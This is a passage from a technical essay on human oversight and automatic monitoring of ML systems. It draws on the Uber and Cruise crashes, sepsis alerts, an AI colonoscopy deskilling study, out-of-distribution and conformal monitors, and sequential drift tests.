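About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond quickly to an alert. But an operator is needed most when the software has not recognised a problem, and then no alert comes in time.

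The operator's decision to watch television at the wheel was misconduct, and one crash cannot establish that reliable automation led to it. The investigators did not measure whether her attention had declined over months of driving. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and an employer should expect attention to drift on a route driven that often. Uber had cameras inside the cars, yet supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two operators to one.

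Uber's Volvo had another safeguard, automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on the operator's attention. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's braking on, put two operators in each car and installed cameras that alerted operators and supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds.

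### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied

If a system misses 4% of hazards and a person misses 6%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 4% × 6% = 0.24%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{system misses})\times P(\text{person misses}\mid\text{system misses})$$

The last factor is the person's miss rate for the particular hazards that the system misses. It is usually higher than 6%, partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 1,000 scans each show a tumour, which is easy to see in 900 of them and hard to see in 100:

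| | Easy (900) | Hard (100) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System misses | 1% | 30% | 39 |
| Doctor misses | 2% | 40% | 58 |
| Both miss | 0.02% | 12% | about 12 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of 3.9% and 5.8% gives an estimate of about 2 tumours missed by both the doctor and the system. The real figure is about 12, even though their errors are independent within each group.

The operator's miss rate can also depend on how good the system is. Let p be the share of hazards that the system misses, and m(p) the share of those that the operator then misses too. The share that both miss, or the combined rate, is p × m(p). If the system misses 1 hazard in 100 and the operator misses a tenth of those, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000. Suppose developers then improve the system tenfold, so that it misses only 1 hazard in 1,000. If the operator pays less attention as a result and misses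 60% of those, the combined rate is 6 in 10,000, only 40% lower than before.

Such a system is still safer than before, and the combined miss rate cannot exceed the system's own. But a developer who wants to count the human check toward the system's safety has to measure m under realistic conditions, which is difficult because real failures are rare. Testers can stage extra failures, but operators who face a failure every hour will stay more alert than operators who face one a year, so the test would overstate how well the human check works.

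### False alarms

Frequent false alarms cause people to rely on a system too little. Staff who have checked many patients for nothing begin to respond to alerts slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. At the University of Michigan, Epic's sepsis model flagged about 38 patients for each one with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend more than six hours to find one such patient.

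A nurse who ignores alerts under these conditions may be making good use of her time, but she can't tell in advance which alerts are worth checking. If staff ignore half of all alerts at random, a model that catches 33% of sepsis cases can help with only about 17% of all cases.

Developers can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system then misses more cases. Staff may also trust a quieter system more and take the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong. Uber's one-second delay similarly reduced false alarms but required the operator to notice real emergencies unaided.

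### Colonoscopy without AI

Long use of a system may also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

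The clinics' equipment switched the AI on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors continued to do some examinations without it. All 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the new system in place:

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
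|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison clinics that never used AI, so something else may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers didn't know how long doctors spent looking or why 37% of the patients had come. They also note that the clinics with the highest initial rates declined most. This could be regression to the mean, in which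 an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

Patients' age explains little of the decline in detection. The median age fell from 62 before the AI arrived to 59 after, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. A fall of five percentage points in the share of older patients would have lowered the overall detection rate by only about one point.

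The clinics' detection rate with the AI on was only 25.3%, which is harder to explain. A randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the clinics from 28.4% to about 34%. Either doctors had become less careful even with the AI running, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI, which supports the first explanation, but the clinics' data fit both.

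"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the decline was not just a change over time, because such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. But that is also a reason to doubt that three months with AI destroyed their skills. The researchers also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which seems more plausible and would be easier to reverse.

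However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as a reassuring sign for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish study justifies further investigation, but it does not establish how large the effect is or that AI caused it.

If the effect is real, it also distorts trials of the AI itself. After the AI arrived, detection was 22.4% in examinations without it and 25.3% in examinations with it, which suggests that the AI raised detection by 3 points. But detection with AI was still 3 points lower than before the AI arrived. As with the hospital alerts, the system may have changed the baseline by which people judge it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. If whole clinics took turns working with and without AI for several months, researchers could separate its effect from other changes.

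### Trust after an error

People often lose trust in a system faster than they gained it, and this can be rational. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that a new tool fails once in 1,000 uses, and thinks the only other possibility is that it fails once in 50. After 100 uses without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the hospital's confidence in the lower rate from 90% to 98%. One failure then reduces it to 75%, and returning to 98% takes more than 150 further uses without a failure. The failure has a larger effect because it is 20 times as likely under the higher rate, whereas each success is only about 2% more likely under the lower one.

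Developers could instead show users which outputs to doubt, for example by displaying the system's confidence. This helps only if the confidence is usually lower when the system is wrong. In Tempe, the changing classifications signaled trouble several seconds before the crash, and a display could have shown them. But the operator was looking elsewhere, so she would have needed an audible alert. If the software often reclassified harmless objects, most of these alerts would have been false alarms.

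A fluent explanation of a wrong answer may also persuade people to accept it. Researchers can test for this by giving people correct and incorrect outputs, with and without explanations. A useful explanation makes people rely less on the incorrect outputs without making them reject the correct ones. If reliance rises equally for both, the explanations have made people more trusting without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest studying "cognitive forcing" techniques, such as asking doctors to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's.

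### Cruise in October 2023

Most people who share a road with driverless cars cannot test them, so they depend on regulators, who in turn depend heavily on what companies report.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling out of traffic is normally a sensible response to a collision, but here it put her at risk of further injury.

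The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated for Cruise and GM. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. What Cruise disclosed depended on the audience:

| Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Staff did not mention the dragging, and the video failed before that part. Cruise sent the full video the same day, but its written report left the dragging out. |
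| California's DMV | Staff did not mention the dragging. They say they played the full video, but the DMV says it saw only part. |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Staff showed the full video and discussed the dragging. |
| Journalists | Staff showed a video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. |

Early news reports had wrongly blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the other driver. Cruise's executives focused on correcting this, and their statements about the other driver were true. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" with regulators and assumed that officials would ask about the dragging. Fortune (2024) quotes the law firm's criticism of this "passive, nontransparent approach".

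The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled its cars and laid off many of its staff. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Two months later, Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the company accepted responsibility in a three-year agreement with prosecutors for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

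The company's admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the agreement doesn't settle what each person intended. Still, an admission against the company's own interest deserves more weight than a finding by a firm it had hired.

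### Harm from the failure and harm from the omission

The dragging physically harmed a pedestrian, and engineers could try to prevent it from happening again by changing how the cars respond after a collision. As with the Waymo recalls, the fault mattered beyond one car because the others presumably ran the same software. The dragging was also evidence about how safe the cars were. Cruise said it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

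The omission did separate damage. Cruise kept its permit for three weeks after the crash, and for at least part of that time the DMV did not know about a dangerous behaviour it might have wanted to stop. The omission also gave regulators reason to doubt Cruise's other reports, and perhaps the five-million-mile figure, since it came from the company.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has discovered a dangerous fault in its cars, and the company then files a report that mentions none. If the company always discloses such faults, the chance falls to zero. If it omits half of them, the chance falls to about 5%. If it omits all of them, the chance stays at 10% because the report provides no evidence. A software update can fix the fault in the cars, but regulators who have caught a company omitting something need independent evidence before they can rely on its reports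 again.

Both fines were for what Cruise reported, and Cruise would probably have avoided them if its first written report had mentioned the dragging. The reason for the suspension is less clear. Quinn Emanuel calls it a "self-inflicted wound" caused by how Cruise dealt with its regulators, but the firm did not assess the safety of the cars, so it could not rule out that the DMV would have suspended the permit over the dragging alone. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes Cruise apologising for both the woman's injuries and the breach of trust.

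## Checking each input while the system runs

People are poor at watching for rare failures, so engineers also build automatic checks. A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs or surroundings during operation and can trigger a response, such as handing control to a person. It has to work without having the correct answer to compare against, because if a car's monitor could reliably identify pedestrians, for example, the car would not need other software to do so.

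### Conditions, familiarity and errors

A monitor can check whether conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the system's output is likely to be wrong. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it, which makes it an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The detector may also fail on a sign that was in the training data, because of how its developers set up the training.

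An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened photographs until a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. At the highest brightness, the classifier still recognised a cat in an image that a strict out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have rejected. It also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog, an error that an OOD detector would have missed. At an intermediate brightness, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, and there is no objective way to decide whether those images count as OOD.

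Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which images they had added. They combined standard image collections with new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks, and tested two networks on each of 27 combinations. An OOD detector should do best on new kinds of object, because a classifier is always wrong about objects it has no label for. But in most of those tests the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it did worse on altered and attacked images.

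In ordinary use, the share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses could be far higher, because OOD inputs are usually rarer than in such tests. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 shows a new kind of object, and the classifier errs on 6.3% of the others, as it did on the unaltered photographs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it gets about 6,294 familiar ones and 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. The detector catches the 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs but misses the rest, which make up 98% of all errors.

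Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how well they catch the system's errors, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. For most purposes this is the better test. But rejecting an unfamiliar input can be worthwhile even when the system would have handled it correctly. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may operate safely in out-of-distribution situations, but its safety argument covers only the intended conditions.

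### Range checks and ODDs defined from data

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with fixed limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the runway's centreline. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also stay within set limits. If any of these six values is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

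Engineers can verify rules like these and sometimes estimate how much they help. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for cars in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope cases arise because the car has left the country, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.

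Separate limits don't exclude dangerous combinations of permitted values. The data-driven ODD that Christensen and colleagues proposed is meant to solve this problem with a bump around each recorded condition. If α_i(x) is the height of bump i at condition x, the combined score is

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

so a condition where two bumps each have a height of 0.5 scores 0.75.

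Christensen and colleagues tried this on data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. In one test they left out a region of flight conditions and checked how much of it each method wrongly included. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, included 54.7% of test points from the region. The bumps included 4.2%, and this fell to 0.55% after the researchers marked points from the region as forbidden.

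A computed ODD shows where the data are dense, but operation may not be safe there. If pilots often flew in dangerous conditions, the ODD will include those conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their method as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. The method can detect when a system has left the recorded conditions, but someone still has to show that the system works within them.

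### Confidence, distance and disagreement

Nobody can write useful limits for the individual pixels of an image, so many detectors use numbers that the neural network computes while it processes the image.

**Confidence.** A classifier computes a score z_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 1, the probability of a cat is about 95%. A monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold.

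These probabilities always add up to 100% across the classes in the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that a cat–dog classifier may therefore label an aeroplane as a cat or dog with high confidence if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. They tested 14 networks with thresholds at which each monitor accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images. The opposite mistake occurs when a familiar photograph shows several objects, because confidence is low when more than one label fits.

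**Distance.** Before it produces an answer, a network converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Developers record the features z of all the training images, and compute the average μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The detector then measures how far a new image is from the nearest class:

$$D(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

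The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a difference of 5 counts for more in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 than in one with a standard deviation of 10.

A network learns only the features that help with its task. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The distance separated dogs from familiar pictures with an area under the curve of only 54%. In tests with larger networks, keeping only the most informative features improved the detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed out-of-distribution (OOD) images to choose those features, and the best choice for one kind of OOD image worked worse for others.

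**Disagreement.** Developers can also train several networks for the same task from different random starting points and compare their answers. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the question. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the networks agree that the picture is ambiguous. To separate the two cases, a detector can use entropy H, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

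$$\text{disagreement}=H(\text{average prediction})-\text{average of }H(\text{each prediction})$$

In bits, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 for the networks that disagree and 1 − 1 = 0 for those that agree.

Training the networks in an ensemble on more data makes their predictions more similar, even for inputs unlike anything in that data. Li and colleagues showed this with a statistical approximation to an ensemble, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

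Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misguided, because training a classifier only on familiar classes does not push it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. This objection only partly applies if the aim is to catch errors, since an ambiguous photograph classified with low confidence deserves a second look even if it shouldn't trigger an OOD alarm. Confident mistakes remain a problem. Larger networks trained on more varied images do better, but progress is slow with OOD images that closely resemble familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues also list these close cases as an open challenge. Such cases matter for safety because a small change in an input can lead to a dangerous action.

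### Conformal prediction

All these detectors need a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from data, with a guarantee about how often the result will be right.

Developers start with a calibration set of n labelled cases that the model did not train on. They give each case a score s_i that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where

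$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$$

and a is the error rate they are willing to accept. For a new input, the system reports every class whose score would be at most q. The set C(x) of reported classes then satisfies

$$P\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-a$$

With 99 calibration cases and a = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the system reports every class with a probability of at least 30%. A clear scan may produce one diagnosis, and an ambiguous scan may produce two. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one diagnosis.

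The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 lowest is 90%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though a bad model's sets will often be too large to be useful.

The same idea applies to positions in an image. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that enlarges the box a network draws around a runway by a margin based on the network's errors on calibration images.

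The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when coverage is poor for one group. If coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the total is still 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions in the field differ from those in the calibration set. Christensen and colleagues used conformal prediction to set their ODD threshold so that it would exclude at most 10% of future conditions that belong inside the ODD. They then tested it on a set of points, some spread evenly over the permitted ranges and others scattered around recorded conditions. The threshold excluded 41% of the points inside the known ODD for the system's vertical component and 54% for its horizontal component. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to conditions that arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

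A calibration set can also be smaller than it looks. Dario and colleagues had 1,458 validation images, but these showed only five runways, and images of the same runway resemble each other. If developers calibrated a threshold on these images and used it at a new airport, the new images would not be exchangeable with the old ones. Developers could instead count each runway as one case, but with only five cases, conformal prediction can guarantee at most 5/6, or 83%, coverage.

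### False alarms when out-of-scope inputs are rare

Conformal prediction can limit how often a detector flags familiar inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar ones. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* explains that such a guarantee is hard to establish because developers have no representative sample of everything outside the scope. They can measure the false-alarm rate, since they have plenty of in-scope data, and they can compare detectors on particular datasets, but they can't work out what share of out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch in use.

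Even a detector with a known and high detection rate can be nearly unusable. Suppose it catches 95% of out-of-scope inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and 1 input in 1,000 is out of scope. For every 100,000 inputs:

| | Out of scope | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

The detector raises 5,090 alarms, of which only 95, or fewer than 2%, are correct. The same arithmetic applies to sepsis alerts when sepsis becomes rare, but out-of-scope inputs may be much rarer than sepsis. To make half of the alarms correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% without losing any detections.

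A camera that takes ten images a second would trigger a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could require three alarms in a row. If the images were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur only once in 8,000 sets of three images, but consecutive images are almost identical, so one false alarm will often be followed by others.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify a false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". That is a clear improvement, but the specification should also include how often out-of-scope inputs are likely to occur. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a 5% false-positive rate means that one in 2 alarms is real or only one in 54.

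### Monitors for vision-based landing

Dario and colleagues compared an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an error monitor on the same task, finding the runway in an image taken during landing. They used synthetic images from a public dataset. Only 64% of its 12,212 training images were inside the ODD they defined, so they discarded the rest. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or drew an extra box.

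The ODD monitor checked the six limits on position and attitude described above. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training data. The error monitor checked the values in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers had drawn boxes around the values that occurred when the network was right about training images, and the monitor rejected a result if its values fell outside those boxes.

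The first three columns of figures give percentages of all test images. The last follows from them and gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
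| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among the accepted ones. The monitors' gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because the gains of monitors that rejected images at random would nearly add up too.

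About 38% of the results that the error monitor rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because the error monitor is the one meant to separate right results from wrong ones. The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions that its evidence covers, and a correct result outside those conditions may be luck.

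In another experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness, each at three levels. The ODD required clear daylight, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the ODD monitor could not detect fog, while the OOD monitor often could. With the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the OOD monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images. However, it also rejected many images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 66.6% of all images. With the lightest noise, it rejected almost every image, although the network still handled 68% of them correctly.

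The OOD monitor's simple measurements missed other damage. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong about 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points. The error monitor was no substitute, since it caught only 4.7 of 81.6 percentage points of error with the strongest noise, perhaps because the noise had also disturbed the internal values it relied on.

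Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, so more advanced ones may well do better. They also leave open what the aircraft should do when a monitor rejects an image, which is a separate design problem.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better error monitor for the same task. They argue that an image can be inside the ODD and cause no disagreement in an ensemble, yet still lack the features the network needs. They split the network's internal values into 512 components. They counted a component as "content" if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as "style" if it did not. Content might be a runway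 edge, and style might be haze or colour. Their monitor uses 34 of these components, mostly content, to judge whether the network has found enough of the runway to be trusted.

The monitor reached an area under the curve of 96%, but on an artificial dataset that the researchers derived from the original images. That figure doesn't depend on how rare bad images are, so it can't show how many false alarms a pilot would get. The method's advantage is that engineers can inspect what the monitor relies on, which they can't easily do with a single confidence score.

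### Changes that leave the inputs alone

The monitors described here compute their result from the input, the measured conditions and the network's response. If the network stays fixed and the inputs and conditions keep the same distribution, the monitors will raise alarms at the same rate even if the outcomes change. Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, could therefore raise the model's error rate from 10% to 30% without triggering more alarms. If a fever came to mean something different during the pandemic, for example, a feverish patient's record would still pass a range check, its distance from the training data would be unchanged, and the models in an ensemble would agree as much as before.

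Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Its threshold comes from old labels, so its coverage can fall below 90% without any visible change in the sets it produces.

Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how often each kind occurs. When the invented hospital cancelled planned operations, each remaining patient was of a kind the model had seen before, but the error rate doubled. Tests on streams of data can reveal this change in the mix of patients, but detecting concept shift still requires labels.

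## Tracking performance after deployment

A few months of patient records might show that a sepsis model has got worse, though a single patient's record cannot. A hospital can compare the model's recent results with its earlier ones to look for drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. It has to choose which figures to track and how large a change should trigger an alarm.

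### What a hospital can track with and without labels

With labels, the hospital can calculate the error rate directly and check calibration. If only 30 of 200 patients with a predicted risk of about 30% developed sepsis, the model probably overestimates risk now, unless staff prevented the other cases. Results by subgroup matter because an average can hide a serious decline. If dialysis patients make up 5% of all patients and the error rate for them rises from 2% to 12%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.5%.

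Without labels, the hospital can still track the model's inputs, its alert rate, and staff complaints. At Michigan, nurses complained about getting too many alerts before anyone had measured whether the model's accuracy had changed.

A common drift test for inputs, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of values below each point x in the old and new data and takes the largest gap:

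$$D=\max_x\,|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures shift by D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's patients were under 60 and 52% of this month's are, D is at least 12 percentage points. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A gap of about 6 points is enough for an alarm with 1,000 patients in each group, but 0.6 points is enough with 100,000, so a large hospital chain will keep detecting shifts too small to matter.

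Even a large change in inputs may do little harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two classes of points that barely overlap. When one class falls from 70% of the data to 30%, the error rate of the best classifier for the old data rises only from about 2% to 3%. In another of the paper's simulations, the classes overlap more, and when one grows from 25% to 75% of the data, the classifier's error rate doubles from about 13% to 26%. A drift test would raise an alarm in both cases, and only labels would show which change was serious.

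Performance can also fall while the inputs look normal. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier that became less precise while tests on its three most important inputs detected no drift. Another measure, computed for all 22 inputs, sometimes exceeded its threshold, but it had also done so before the drift began.

### False alarms and sample sizes

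Suppose a hospital runs a drift test every day at the 5% level, and nothing changes for 30 days. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. To lower that chance to 5%, the hospital would have to run each test at a level of about 0.17%, which makes real changes harder to detect. It would also have to decide in advance how many days to test, although monitoring has no natural end.

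Labels avoid the problem of harmless shifts, but the hospital needs many of them. Suppose the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% "power") with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of labelled cases it needs from each of the two periods is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.02)^2}\approx 3{,}800$$

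The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A hospital that labels 50 cases a day would need 76 days to collect the new sample, and the model would make about 38 extra errors in that time. The hospital would need about 13,800 cases per period to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%. It would have to label about 76,000 randomly chosen patients per period to detect a rise from 2% to 3% among dialysis patients, since only one in 20 patients is on dialysis. It could label dialysis patients more often than others, but it would have to know beforehand to watch this group.

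### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

The hospital would rather not wait 76 days before looking at the results. But if it repeats an ordinary test as labels come in, false alarms build up again. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but with repeated checks as the data grew to 1,000 cases, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

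Sequential tests solve this problem, and a betting game shows how. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model's error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. After each labelled case, she multiplies her money by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 if the model was wrong, and by 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99 if it was right. If the error rate is still 2%, the average factor is

$$0.02\times\frac{0.03}{0.02}+0.98\times\frac{0.97}{0.98}=1$$

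so the game is fair and she cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that a player in a fair game ever multiplies her money by 20 to at most 1 in 20. A hospital that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every patient for ten years.

If the error rate has risen to 3%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 1,400 cases on average. That is fewer than 3,800 mainly because this game takes the old rate of 2% as known. With the same bets, a rise to 6% would trigger the alarm after about 220 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for its own method, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in loss.

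Podkopaev and Ramdas turned this kind of reasoning into a method for monitoring deployed models. From the original test data, they compute an upper bound U on the model's old error rate. After each new labelled case, they compute a lower bound L_t on its error rate in use. One way to do so is to play a similar game against every possible error rate at once, and rule out each rate against which the gambler has won enough. The monitor raises an alarm when

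$$L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where ε_tol is the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate. If both bounds are correct and the true increase is within the tolerance, L_t cannot exceed the right-hand side. A false alarm can therefore happen only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The method requires independent cases, labels for at least some of them, and a loss with a known maximum. It makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it can detect concept shift, which input tests miss. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits several kinds of altered image and tested for a 10-point rise in errors. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered an alarm, though it was arguably the least disturbing change to a human eye.

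The guarantee against false alarms makes the method slow to react to small changes. In one simulation with 1,000 original test cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If a hospital measured an error rate of 2% and got a U of 3%, a true rise to 3% would almost never trigger an alarm, even with no tolerance and however many new cases the hospital labelled. To detect that rise reliably, the hospital would need a larger original test set.

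A long record of good performance also delays the alarm. When the error rate keeps changing, the method tracks its average since launch. If the model errs on 2% of its first 10,000 cases and then on 10%, about 3,300 more cases pass before the average reaches 4%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any one of the tests does. False alarms then become certain in the long run, so the hospital can only limit how often they occur on average.

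### Weighted conformal martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to detect harmful changes sooner and identify their cause. The method measures the model's error on each new labelled case and compares it with the errors on earlier cases. The p-value is the share of errors that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, as in conformal prediction, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model has got worse, small p-values become more common.

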